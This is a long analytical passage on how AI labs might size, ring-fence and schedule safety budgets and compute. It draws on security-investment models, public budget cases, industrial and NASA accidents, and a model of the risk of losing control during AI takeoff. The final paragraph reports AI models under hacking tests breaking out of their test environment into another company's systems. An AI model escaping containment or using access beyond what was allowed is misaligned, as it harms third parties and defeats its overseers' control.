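Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned this into a model of how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Without extra spending, an attack succeeds with probability *v*, the vulnerability. With extra spending *z*, the probability falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one, so the expected loss without extra spending is *vL*. The company chooses *z* to maximise

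$$(v - S(z,v)) \times L - z.$$

Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar helps but less than the one before, and that no finite amount makes the information perfectly safe. They then work through two families of formulas for how spending reduces the danger:

$$S_1 = \frac{v}{(\alpha z + 1)^{\beta}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_2 = v^{\alpha z + 1}.$$

The numbers *α* and *β* describe how effective the spending is. In both families, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or roughly 37 percent, of the expected loss, and in most cases it is well below that.

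The limit takes only a few lines to derive for the second family. If *a* stands for −*α* ln *v*, the probability of a successful attack is *v* multiplied by *e*<sup>−*az*</sup>. Another dollar is worth exactly a dollar when *avLe*<sup>−*az*</sup> = 1, which gives *z* = ln(*avL*)/*a*. Dividing by the expected loss and writing *y* for *avL* gives

$$\frac{z}{vL} = \frac{\ln y}{y},$$

and this fraction is largest when *y* = *e*, where it equals 1/*e*.

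#### An example with stolen model weights

Suppose the theft of a model's weights would cost a lab $2 billion. The lab sees a 50 percent chance of a serious attempt this year and a 40 percent chance that an attempt would succeed without extra protection. *L* is then $1 billion and the expected loss is $400 million. With the first formula and *β* set to 1, the best spending is

$$z = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha v L} - 1}{\alpha}.$$

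The table shows the result for four assumptions about how well security spending works.

| Cost of halving the chance of success | Best spending | Share of expected loss | Remaining chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | Nothing | 0 percent | 40 percent |
| $100 million | $100 million | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| $25 million | $75 million | 19 percent | 10 percent |
| $6.25 million | $44 million | 11 percent | 5 percent |

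When security is very expensive, even the first dollar barely pays for itself. As it gets cheaper, the best budget rises at first, then falls once the lab can get most of the benefit for less money. A security team can often use past attacks and test break-ins to estimate the cost of halving the risk of theft. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for research on controlling future AI systems, so even someone who knew the expected loss exactly couldn't say which row applied.

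The 37 percent is also easy to misread as a share of the budget. For this lab, it means at most $147 million, or about 1.5 percent of total spending if the lab spends $10 billion a year.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies the model to a fictional maker of household appliances with 20 sets of information. The company adds $1 million at a time to each set until the next million would reduce expected losses by less than $1 million. Two of the sets are worth $100 million each, but one has a 20 percent chance of a breach and the other has an 80 percent chance. Under the paper's assumptions, the safer set should get $4 million and the more exposed one $3 million, because spending reduces the risk faster on the exposed set and the company runs out of worthwhile improvements sooner. The best spending is 20 percent of the expected loss for the safer set and less than 4 percent for the exposed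 one, so a single percentage would be wrong even within one company.

#### When the 37 percent limit fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their limit applied to every formula that met their assumptions. Mathematicians later extended it to many more formulas. But Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a formula that meets all the original assumptions and calls for spending close to 50 percent of the expected loss. Willemson also relaxed one technical condition about how smoothly the returns decline, and found cases where the share is close to 100 percent.

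These cases arise when a known sum will remove nearly all of the danger and returns hardly decline as spending rises. If $390 million would end a threat with an expected loss of $400 million, and each dollar of it would reduce that loss by slightly more than a dollar, the company should spend nearly all of the $390 million. Willemson also sees no reason to think that either of Gordon and Loeb's families describes a real threat.

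Gordon and Loeb's result also changes when attackers act strategically. Their model treats the chance of an attack as fixed, but thieves choose their targets and how much effort to put in. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models both sides and finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. The original model recommends too little across broad ranges of initial vulnerability. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) also drops the fixed threat, by letting attacks arrive in bursts. A fixed yearly share suits such attacks poorly if it provides the same amount in a quiet month as in a bad one.

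The original model also includes only the company's own losses. If the theft in the example would also cost other people $8 billion, the total expected loss is $2 billion instead of $400 million. If spending $25 million on security halves the risk, the best amount to spend is about $199 million for society, compared with $75 million for the lab.

Gordon and Loeb write that their model isn't meant for protecting national or public assets, or for any situation "where a loss could be catastrophic". The model treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, and few people would accept that if the larger loss meant ruin. People also disagree deeply about the inputs for an AI takeover. Someone who puts the chance at 25 percent will calculate an expected loss 25 times as large as that of someone who puts it at 1 percent, so the formula's result would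 mostly reflect what each of them already believed.

### Security's share of IT budgets

Industry surveys commonly find that companies spend around a tenth of their information technology budget on security, though the figure varies a lot between sectors and surveys. Managers use such benchmarks to check whether their spending is far out of line with their competitors', but a benchmark can't show that the competitors are spending the right amount.

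There appears to be no credible estimate of how much a higher security share reduces breaches. A simple comparison of companies could even suggest that security spending causes breaches. Banks spend heavily because criminals target them, companies often raise their budgets after an attack, and companies with better monitoring discover breaches that others would miss.

Frequent breaches don't prove that companies spend too little, either. In Gordon and Loeb's model, the ideal level of spending often leaves some risk in place. In the weights example, a lab that spends the ideal $75 million still faces a 10 percent chance that an attempted theft will succeed. Yet Gordon and Loeb cite a survey published in 2001, in which 91 percent of respondents had detected a breach in the previous year, as a sign that many firms weren't investing enough.

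The benchmark also uses the wrong base for an AI developer, because most companies use computers to support the business and an AI lab uses them to make its product. If Anthropic counted all its compute as information technology, spending a tenth of its third-quarter compute bill on security would come to about $1 billion in three months. A lab could perhaps apply the benchmark to its office systems, but it should calculate the cost of protecting its models separately.

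### What can justify a number

A company can work out item by item what monitoring, security and routine testing require. For research, it can ask the safety team what they would do with a larger share. Suppose a lab gives safety 6 percent of all its compute and asks the team to rank its plans for another 6 percentage points. The first two points would go to experiments that researchers have already designed but can't run. The next two would go to repeating the most promising ones on larger models. For the last two, the team has ideas but nobody to work on them. These answers support raising the share to 10 percent now, and hiring more people before raising it to 12.

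The leaders still have to decide whether those experiments are worth more than what other teams would do with the compute. Their answer depends partly on how likely they think a catastrophe is, and no formula will settle disagreements about that. The safety team also has a reason to exaggerate its needs, but an outside reviewer can check whether its projects are ready and useful.

Nuclear construction costs, other companies' budgets and parity with capabilities can't justify a particular percentage. At most, they are a reason to ask a company with a very low share to explain it. A modelled delay can support a ceiling on capability research for someone who accepts the model, but it can't support a minimum share for safety.

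The right share will change, so the rule for revising it may matter more than the starting number. Bengio and colleagues favour policies that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. That idea supports ptd's use of a trigger better than the nuclear comparison supports 25 percent. A lab could start at 10 percent and commit to a new review whenever a model passes a named test of dangerous skills. The share would then rise to 15 percent unless an outside reviewer found that the safety team couldn't use the extra compute.

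## Keeping the money from being diverted or cut

A lab that has chosen a percentage still has to make sure the safety team gets and keeps its resources. India's railways and England's local councils both had reserved budgets that lost money to other uses. A refinery explosion and a space shuttle accident in the United States show what can happen when safety work has no protected budget.

### India's rail safety fund

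India's finance minister announced a national rail safety fund, the Rashtriya Rail Sanraksha Kosh, in the budget for 2017–18. It was to provide 1 trillion rupees over five years for renewing track and other equipment critical to safety. Each year the government would pay in 150 billion rupees and the railways would add 50 billion from their own income.

*Derailment in Indian Railways* (2022), a report by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, found that the government had paid its share. The table shows what the railways paid, in billions of rupees.

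| Year | Planned | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 50 | 0 |
| 2018–19 | 50 | 30.2 |
| 2019–20 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 2020–21 | 50 | 10.0 |
| Total | 200 | 42.3 |

The railways fell short by 79 percent, which left the whole fund with about 80 percent of its planned income over the four years. The auditors attributed the shortfall to the railways' weak finances. In practice, the railways paid their other bills first and gave the safety fund what remained. An AI lab would repeat the mistake if it gave its safety team the compute left over after training models and serving customers, instead of setting the team's share aside first.

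The auditors also checked 11,464 vouchers from four sample months and found 482 million rupees of spending that the fund wasn't meant to cover. Lifts, escalators and other passenger amenities made up nearly two-thirds of it. The rest included salaries, a foot massager, crockery and winter jackets.

These purchases are embarrassing, but they came to only 1.6 percent of the money in the sample. At that rate, improper entries would total about 8 billion rupees of the fund's spending in its first three years, while the railways failed to pay in 118 billion over the same period. The 8 billion figure is rough because the auditors chose the divisions with the most derailments, but the missing contributions were clearly the bigger problem.

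Money also shifted towards less urgent work. The fund's rules gave priority to track and level crossings, because derailments and level-crossing accidents made up about 90 percent of all accidents. But their share of spending fell from 82 to 74 percent in two years, while spending outside all the official priorities more than doubled, to 10 billion rupees. Some of the fund may also have replaced older spending, since about half of it went to track renewal, which the railways had previously paid for from a separate depreciation fund.

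Some offices returned money but left safety work undone. In 2017–18 the Mysore division returned 122 million rupees from one budget heading. It never started six projects under the same heading to install height gauges at road underpasses, citing a lack of funds. A missing height gauge had caused an accident in the division in May 2017.

Exposing the shortfalls wasn't enough to fix them. While examining the 2020–21 budget, a parliamentary committee complained that the fund's purpose was "gradually being eroded", and the railways then paid only a fifth of that year's contribution. The railways had paid nothing in the fund's first year, but the Comptroller and Auditor General of India didn't present the full audit to parliament until December 2022. That was nearly five years after the first year ended, long enough for an AI lab to train several generations of models.

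### England's public health grant

In April 2013 the British government moved responsibility for many of England's public health services from the National Health Service to local councils, along with a ring-fenced grant to pay for them. A year later, *Raiding the public health budget* (Iacobucci, 2014) reported replies from 143 councils about how they were using the money. Of these, 45 had ended at least one service since the transfer. Some were combining contracts or dropping services that weren't working, but many councils were also using the grant to support other services that faced cuts.

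Sheffield openly described how it used its public health grant to relieve its general budget. The city cut the value of most of its public health contracts by 11 percent, which freed about £3 million from a grant of about £30 million. It spent that money on breastfeeding support, early-years work and help for victims of domestic abuse, which it had previously paid for from its general budget. All of these arguably improve public health, so Sheffield could report the whole grant as public health spending without making false entries. But this substitution, an example of fungibility, took £3 million from the earlier contracts and saved the general budget the same amount.

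Sheffield's director of public health, Jeremy Wight, replied that the government had cut the council's other funding so deeply that these services were at risk. Duncan Selbie, who ran the national public health agency, argued that a council's duty was to improve people's health, not to preserve particular services. Council leaders dismissed the findings as "scaremongering", according to The MJ's *Council bosses blast health cash claims*. Their defence is partly persuasive, because the grant kept the services open if Sheffield would otherwise have closed them, and Iacobucci doesn't show that people's health got worse. But the ring-fence hadn't protected public health from pressure on the council's general budget.

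A rule that held Sheffield's own health-related spending at its earlier level would have prevented the switch, but it might also have forced deeper cuts elsewhere, such as in social care. An AI lab would face the same choice if a product reliability team lost its funding and managers wanted to move its staff onto the safety share.

The ring-fence also didn't stop the government from cutting the grant itself. *Public health—the frontline cuts begin* (Iacobucci, 2016) reports that councils said they had cut addiction, sexual health and weight management services after the government reduced that year's grant by 6 percent. Outright misuse has also continued. *How to deliver on the shift from sickness to prevention*, by the British doctors' union, the BMA, cites a finding that Barking and Dagenham council misused nearly £2 million.

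The government now reserves parts of the grant for particular services. Its circular *Public health ring-fenced grant financial year 2026 to 2027* (2026) sets the total at £4.404 billion and reserves £152.8 million of it for helping people stop smoking and another sum for drug and alcohol services. This makes it harder for councils to move money between services, even when they have a good reason to. Governments have also created temporary funds outside the main grant, and The King's Fund, a health think tank, finds that this has made the total hard to track. If a lab kept announcing special safety funds alongside its main share, its total safety spending would also be hard to track.

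### When every department has to cut

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The escaping vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. In its 2007 report, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, traced some of the causes to the refinery's budgets.

BP had acquired the refinery by merging with Amoco, and in 1999 it told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent. The target didn't specify which costs to cut, so managers had to choose. Maintenance and training are tempting to cut because production isn't affected at first. The refinery's central training department shrank from 28 people to 8, and operators had no simulator on which to practise dangerous start-ups. An internal study in 2002 found that maintenance spending had fallen by 41 percent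 during the 1990s, much of it under Amoco. BP's executives still asked for another 25 percent cut for 2005.

These cuts are consistent with what went wrong. The operators were poorly prepared for a difficult start-up, and a level gauge and an alarm on the tower didn't work. In 2002 BP had also chosen a cheaper option instead of connecting the unit's vent to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour. Tired operators and outdated procedures also contributed, and we can't tell from one accident how much a larger budget would have reduced the danger.

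A fixed share doesn't protect safety spending when a lab cuts its whole budget. Suppose a lab promises to spend 10 percent of its budget on safety, which is $100 million out of $1 billion a year, and then cuts every budget by 25 percent. Safety spending falls to $75 million, but the lab has kept its promise because that is still 10 percent of the total. If monitoring its existing products costs $60 million however much the lab spends elsewhere, the money left for safety research falls from $40 million to $15 million. Monitoring and other routine safety work therefore need a minimum sum as well as a percentage.

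### Safety staff who depended on the programme they checked

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

One weakness was that the shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who reviewed its work. Each programme's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy" from NASA's space centres. Programmes therefore came to "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". The board worried that pressure over cost and schedule could unintentionally influence these experts. The experts also couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own, so they usually had less information than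 the people they faced in meetings.

NASA had received warnings for years about letting programmes fund safety offices. Congress required separate safety offices after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but the programmes kept paying for them. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA created a safety office at headquarters but again left much of the funding with the programmes. GAO, the congressional auditor, recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA didn't adopt it.

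The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, which would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide every request to waive one, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The headquarters safety office would also get its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. The board's plan combined secure funding with a veto power that the ethics researchers in the Human Genome Project never had.

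The board based this advice partly on comparisons with other organisations. The US Navy's nuclear reactor programme keeps technical and funding authority over safety separate from programme management, and had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation independently checks rockets for the Air Force. Launches it helped verify failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Neither comparison isolates the effect of independent funding, because the Navy also trains its people intensively, and military and commercial launches may differ in many other ways. The Aerospace Corporation had about 3,200 employees, so independent checking on this scale is also expensive.

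#### What NASA did

*Management Makeover* (Government Executive, 2005) reports that by April 2005 NASA had set up an independently funded technical authority and given its safety chief control of a separate budget. Individual experts across the agency first held this authority, and a headquarters fund paid for their work. In 2006 NASA's new administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving the authority into the space centres' engineering departments, which brought it closer to the people doing the technical work.

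The separate funding survived this change. NASA (2013) states the principle that "projects don't check their own work". Under rules that NASA later explained to its staff, the person who serves as a project's technical authority belongs to the centre's engineering department, and that department's managers sign their performance review. The technical authority is funded from outside the project but sits on its review boards.

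In 2006, managers of the space shuttle programme decided to launch STS-121, and officials outside the programme appealed because foam might break off the fuel tank. In NASA's *From the Administrator* (2013), Griffin, then the agency's administrator, says he settled the dispute himself after lower levels failed to agree, and he considers this a case of the process working well. He approved the launch, and the crew returned safely. The objectors did get a hearing at the top, though one safe flight can't show that they were wrong about the risk.

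Separate funding doesn't protect safety staff when the whole agency shrinks. In its 2025 report, NASA's outside safety panel listed adequate resources and independence from cost and schedule pressure among its principles for technical authority (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*). The panel also warned that NASA was losing the technical oversight it needed, as budget cuts reduced the agency's staff to its smallest since 1960 (SpaceQ, *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*).

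### Rules for a lab's safety budget

#### A budget holder outside the product line

Whoever controls a lab's safety share shouldn't also be responsible for releasing products or training more capable models. The lab could give the budget to a safety chief who reports to a board committee that sets the chief's pay and must approve any dismissal. The lab would have to pay for another senior manager, and some decisions would take longer.

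A separate safety unit can also lose touch with the engineers who build the models. It might study last year's model, miss a change in training methods, or design safeguards that don't fit the product. A lab could partly solve this by copying NASA's later arrangement. For example, if it has 40 safety researchers, 25 could sit with the training and product teams while the safety unit pays them, reviews their performance and allocates their compute.

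People who work closely with a team can become reluctant to criticise it. The Columbia board raised this concern about quality inspectors placed inside the division that prepared shuttles for flight. Moving researchers to a different team every year or two would help, as would the Navy reactor programme's practice of rotating headquarters staff through field jobs. Teams lose some time and knowledge with each move.

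#### Compute by quota

OpenAI's Superalignment team had to request extra compute, and managers often refused. With a quota, the cluster's scheduling software starts the safety team's jobs automatically until they use up the team's share. A manager who wants that compute for something else then has to take it away openly.

The main drawback of reserving chips is that some sit idle. Suppose a lab has 100,000 identical chips and reserves 10,000 for safety, but the safety team uses only 7,000 on average. Without lending, 3 percent of the lab's compute goes unused. The scheduler can lend the spare chips to other teams if their jobs save their progress and stop when the safety team needs the chips back. Interruptions waste some work, and borrowed chips don't suit a long training run, but the lab still gets to use much of the compute that would otherwise sit idle.

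A quota can also provide enough hours but too few chips at once. The team's 10,000 chips supply 1.68 million chip-hours a week. An experiment that needs 30,000 chips for two days uses only 1.44 million, but the team can't run it within its quota. The lab could let the team book the extra chips a month ahead and give back the hours later. Other teams would have to plan around the booking, which could be a serious problem if it interrupted a large training run.

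#### Transfers and cuts

American states can transfer up to half of their highway safety money, but that limit would be far too loose for a lab whose managers face a new product deadline every few months. A lab might let executives borrow up to 5 percent of the safety team's quarterly allocation if they repay it in the next quarter. The board committee would have to vote on anything larger, and on any proposal to apply general savings targets to the safety budget, lower the safety percentage, or charge an existing team's costs to the safety share.

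Board approval takes time, and a lab may need compute urgently, for example to investigate a cyberattack. An emergency exception that expires after a few days would cover most such cases. Directors who get all their information from the chief executive may also approve whatever they are asked to, so the safety chief should be able to put the opposing case to them directly.

#### Unspent resources

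Unspent money should normally stay in the safety budget. If it lapses at the end of the year, the team has a reason to spend it before then, even on work of little value, and if other departments can reclaim it, managers have a reason to delay the safety team's hiring.

Carrying over compute is harder because nobody can store a chip-hour. The lab can only promise the team more hours later, and if its total compute doubles in the meantime, those hours will be half as large a share. The lab could record the debt in percentage points instead. If the team is entitled to 10 percent of the lab's compute but uses only 8 percent in one quarter, it could claim up to 12 percent in a later quarter.

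A large claim could disrupt everyone else's plans, so the lab might cap the balance at one quarter's allocation, as China limits companies' unspent safety money. The board committee should investigate any balance near the cap.

#### Refusals and reports of breaches

The safety team will sometimes need more than its quota, and managers will sometimes postpone its bookings. The lab should record each refusal or delay, including the amount of compute, the reason and the manager responsible. Every quarter, it could publish the total chip-hours the team requested, received and was refused. Competitors might learn something about the lab's capacity from these totals.

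Publication might also lead the safety team to request more than it needs, to make the refusals look worse, and lead managers to discourage requests before anyone files them. An outside auditor could check a sample of refused projects to see whether they were ready to run, and privately ask researchers whether they had given up making requests.

Staff who run the cluster may be the first to notice that the safety team isn't getting its share of compute, but they may be afraid to speak openly, like Kahn's sources on OpenAI. A lab should let employees report a breach directly to the board committee or the auditor, and guarantee in their contracts that they won't lose their jobs or equity for an honest report. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law, but breaking a voluntary budget rule might not count as either.

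The lab would have to spend time investigating reports, some of them mistaken, and give the auditor access to confidential records. The protection also requires a precise written rule, because without one an employee can't tell whether the lab has broken its promise.

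## Fixed shares compared with flexible spending

Rules that stop managers from taking a safety team's resources also make it harder to move those resources to where they would do more good. How much harm this does depends mainly on how steady the need for safety work is and how quickly the team can turn extra resources into useful work.

### Budgets that expire

The best measurements of waste under a rigid budget come from the United States government, where most federal agencies must commit their yearly money by September 30 or return it to the Treasury. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) analyzes 14.6 million contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies did 8.7 percent of this spending in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. A former purchasing officer on the West Coast said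 that at 9 p.m. every September 30 he got a call from the East Coast, where the fiscal year had just ended, asking what he could still buy in his remaining three hours.

Liebman and Mahoney explain the surge with a simple model. An agency can't know in October whether an emergency will come in June, so it holds some money back. If none comes, the agency gains nothing by returning the money, so it buys things worth less than they cost.

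The late purchases were also rated worse. Among 686 large information technology projects, those that began in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower quality rating. About 49 percent of last-week spending went to projects in the bottom two of five quality bands, compared with 9 percent of spending in the rest of the year. A few very large, low-rated projects account for much of that gap. By number of projects, the shares are 11 and 6 percent.

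The Department of Justice avoided the year-end surge in its technology spending. It may put unused money into a fund for technology projects in later years, and only 3.4 percent of its technology spending came in the last week of the year, compared with 12.1 percent at other agencies. Its other purchases, which have no such fund, were timed much like the rest of the government's. Liebman and Mahoney estimate that the right to carry money over cut the last-week share by 9.5 percentage points. It may also have improved project quality, but the evidence is very thin because the data include only one year-end project from the department.

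In simulations fitted to these patterns, an agency that could carry over all its unspent money would deliver the same value with 13 percent less money. Even a two-month extension would provide about two-thirds of the benefit. But if the agency expected Congress to cut next year's budget by the amount it carried over, it would go back to spending everything it had left in September.

The waste in these figures comes from the spending deadline, which an unprotected annual budget would also have. The figures therefore strongly support letting a safety team keep what it doesn't use, but they are only weak evidence against reserving a share for it. A team with a compute quota could waste it in a similar way, by running filler jobs so that nobody can call the quota too large. Lending out the team's spare chips and crediting it for them, as described earlier, would remove most of the reason to do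 this.

### How quickly a team can use more

A lab that triples its safety compute overnight doesn't triple its safety research, because people still have to design the experiments, check the results and decide which ones to pursue, and new researchers take months to hire and train. Flexible spending has an advantage because managers can raise the budget as the team grows, while a fixed share can set aside resources before the lab has enough researchers to use them.

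AI agents could loosen this limit for some problems. For example, if a lab wants a model to stop flattering users and has a test that measures how often the model flatters them, agents can try many methods and keep the ones that work. The lab could then use compute to do research without hiring many people.

When no test can show which ideas are good, people have to choose between the agents' proposals, and their judgement can become the bottleneck. Suppose a team of 20 researchers can each assess five proposals a week, and their agents produce 400 a week. Doubling the agents' compute gives the team 800 proposals, but it can still assess only 100. The team would do better to use the extra compute on problems with a clear test, or to run the proposals it has already chosen at a larger scale.

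A single figure for absorptive capacity can mislead. A lab might be able to use 10 percent more compute next month on known, measurable failures, but only 1 percent more on the open question of how to control systems more capable than today's. Its leaders would set the share too low if they looked only at the 1 percent figure, and they might fill the whole share with whatever is easiest to measure if they looked only at the 10 percent figure.

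### Gan's model of when to spend

Gan asks how a lab should spread its safety compute over time. The model covers one lab during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can take over the lab's coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

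The danger is a permanent loss of human control. Part of this risk builds up with each month the lab spends at a given level of capability, and part comes with each step to a higher level. Three-quarters of the risk comes in the second half of the lab's rise in capability.

Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger. In Gan's baseline, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab also learns from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. If safety gets *s* percent of compute, the lab learns at

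$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5}}$$

times its normal speed. A share of 14.8 percent gives 1.36, so almost tripling safety's compute speeds up learning by 36 percent.

Finally, Gan adds up the danger over the whole period. If the total is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is

$$1 - e^{-H}.$$

At full speed *H* is 1.39, which gives 75 percent.

A regulator then allows the lab to move compute from customers to safety until customers have lost 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of service. Capability research keeps its half of the compute, so new models arrive on the same dates as before. The table compares ways of using that allowance.

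| Safety share | Total danger (*H*) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout (full speed) | 1.39 | 75 percent |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 0.86 | 58 percent |
| 25.8 percent, then 5 percent | 0.74 | 52 percent |
| More than a third, falling in steps to 5 percent | 0.71 | 51 percent |

Customers lose the same amount under the last three rules. Starting with a high safety share works better because knowledge gained in the second month reduces the danger in every later month. Using compute for safety early also takes less away from customers, since the lab has fewer chips and weaker models then. A rule that changes the share once gets more than four-fifths of the more complicated rule's improvement over a constant share.

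Under Gan's formula, the "early" period of high safety share lasts until about month 12 of 18. The lab has made only 30 percent of its progress by then, because progress accelerates as models help with the research. The safety team then loses four-fifths of its compute at once. A real lab would struggle to make that cut without losing people it might need again.

All these figures depend on assumed risks, and so does the gap between the rules. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the constant share cuts it to 16 percent and the falling share to 14. The gap also narrows as customers give up more of the value of their services. If they gave up 69 percent, the constant share would cut the risk to 31 percent and the falling share to 30.

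### Does starting high depend on the assumptions?

Several of Gan's assumptions favour early spending. In the baseline, learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount, so the lab learns as much from 5 percent of a small cluster as from 5 percent of one eight times larger. Knowledge about weak models protects equally well against strong ones. Better models make capability research ten times as fast for the same compute but don't speed up safety research. The safety team can also use a fivefold increase in compute from the first day.

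The next table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time. The top row gives Gan's results, and the other rows apply each change to Gan's equations with the same safety shares and switch. Each figure is the probability of catastrophe in percent.

| Assumption | 5 percent throughout | 14.8 percent throughout | 25.8 percent, then 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 75 | 58 | 52 |
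| Learning also grows with the amount of compute | 59 | 35 | 31 |
| Early knowledge loses half its effect by the end | 87 | 77 | 74 |
| The extra compute is useless for three months | 75 | 61 | 58 |
| The extra compute is useless for six months | 75 | 64 | 64 |
| Safety research becomes ten times as productive | 82 | 69 | 69 |

The second row assumes that learning from dedicated compute grows with the square root of the lab's total compute. The last row holds constant the total knowledge gained at a 5 percent share, so more of it arrives late, which raises the full-speed risk to 82 percent.

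The high early share keeps its lead when learning depends on the amount of compute, and about half of its lead when knowledge ages. The lead disappears if the team needs six months before it can use extra compute, because half of the high-spending period is wasted. It also disappears if AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. With both a six-month delay and a tenfold speed-up, the constant share does better, at 72 percent against 75 percent for the high early share.

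Other schedules, such as one that switches later, might still beat a constant share in these cases. Gan shows that the best ratio of safety to customer compute rises over time only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive during the takeoff period, and even that might not be enough. A large speed-up seems more plausible for research on failures that a test can measure than on questions that depend on human judgement.

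Absorptive capacity is probably the most important of these assumptions for a lab deciding today, because the lab can increase it. Hiring reviewers, building test environments and preparing experiments before the share rises would shorten the delay. A lab that can't do this has little reason to prefer a very high early share to a steady one.

The model also leaves out danger after the takeoff period. If the danger continued at its final rate, Gan's constant rule would still leave a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, and no division of the compute from the first 18 months would make the lab safe.

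### Committing before anyone knows how well safety research works

A company or legislator has to choose a percentage without knowing how productive safety research will be. Gan tests how much this uncertainty matters with 13 possible technologies. In some, safety research is half or a quarter as productive as in the baseline. In others, its lessons fade, or the danger continues after the takeoff period. A regulator picks one constant share that customers can afford in all 13 cases, and Gan compares it with the constant share the regulator would have picked with full knowledge.

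In the ten cases where safety work doesn't also advance capability, fixing the share in advance is at most 0.15 percentage points worse than flexible spending with the same 11.5 percent allowance. More safety compute lowers the risk in nearly all of these cases, so the best policy is to buy as much as customers can afford, and that amount doesn't depend on how well the research works.

In Gan's spillover cases, a unit of safety compute advances capability by the same amount as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Better models then arrive sooner, which benefits customers, so they give up less for the safety share than the regulator expected. A regulator who knew this would have chosen more safety. The choice made in advance is therefore up to 5.9 points worse than the informed one.

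A safety share still reduces the risk in the simplest spillover case. The advance choice cuts it from 75 to about 59 percent, almost exactly as much as it does without spillover. The 5.4 points lost in that case are a further reduction that was possible but missed. On this reasoning, a lab that finds its safety work is also improving its products should raise the safety share.

A regulator loses little by choosing the share in advance, but could lose much more by ruling out any later change. Gan's 0.15-point difference is between two constant shares, whereas the best falling share in the baseline beats the constant one by 6.7 points.

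Fixing where the compute comes from may also be unwise. Taking a percentage point from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models. With the 11.5 percent allowance, Gan finds that taking compute from customers sacrifices less if the lab can quickly give them the compute that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff period. If capability research uses more than 64 percent of the lab's compute, taking compute from research sacrifices less whatever happens later.

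Anthropic's accounts show how quickly the answer can change. At least 62 percent of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers in 2025, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. These figures include free users and some safety work, so they aren't conclusive. Taken at face value, though, they crossed Gan's threshold within a year. A rule that made customers pay for all extra safety compute would have been reasonable in 2025 but probably wrong in 2026.

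### Shares that change at milestones

A company can write changes to the share into the rule, which gives it some flexibility without leaving the share to its managers' discretion. Gan's two-stage share, for example, changes when AI reaches a set level of capability. The timing doesn't have to be exact. If the switch comes anywhere between 10 and 50 percent of the way through the rise in capability, and the shares are adjusted to match, the risk stays between 52 and 54 percent.

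Gan's safety share falls as AI improves, while the proposal for 25 percent of compute at a set capability score would raise the safety share. Both could be right because they cover different work. Gan's share pays for research, whose results last. Monitoring protects only while it runs, and it becomes more necessary as models become more dangerous. A sensible schedule might therefore start with a high research share and lower it slowly while raising the budget for monitoring and security at each milestone. Total safety spending could stay level or grow.

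A company has a reason to announce a milestone early if reaching it lowers the safety share, and to explain away a high test score if reaching it raises the share. An outside evaluator should therefore decide when a model has reached the milestone, using tests named in advance.

A milestone also helps only if it comes at the right time relative to the danger. Capability tests only roughly predict what a model will do in practice, and an incident can reveal a problem at a capability level considered safe under the schedule.

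### A reserve for incidents

A lab can prepare for surprises by reserving compute that goes to safety only after a defined event, such as an AI agent escaping from its test environment or an evaluator finding that a safeguard doesn't work. Between incidents, the lab can sell this compute to customers on terms that let the lab take it back at short notice.

Adding safety compute only during incidents can use much less compute than a permanent increase. A lab that expects two incidents a year, each needing an extra 10 percent of its compute for two months, will use an extra 3.3 percent on average over the year. Raising the permanent safety share by 10 points to cover the same incidents would use three times as much, although the team might do useful research with the extra compute in the quiet months.

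OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that a frontier lab would use such a reserve often. Between July and September, the company disclosed at least three occasions when it had halted some use or training of its own models. In the best-known case, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

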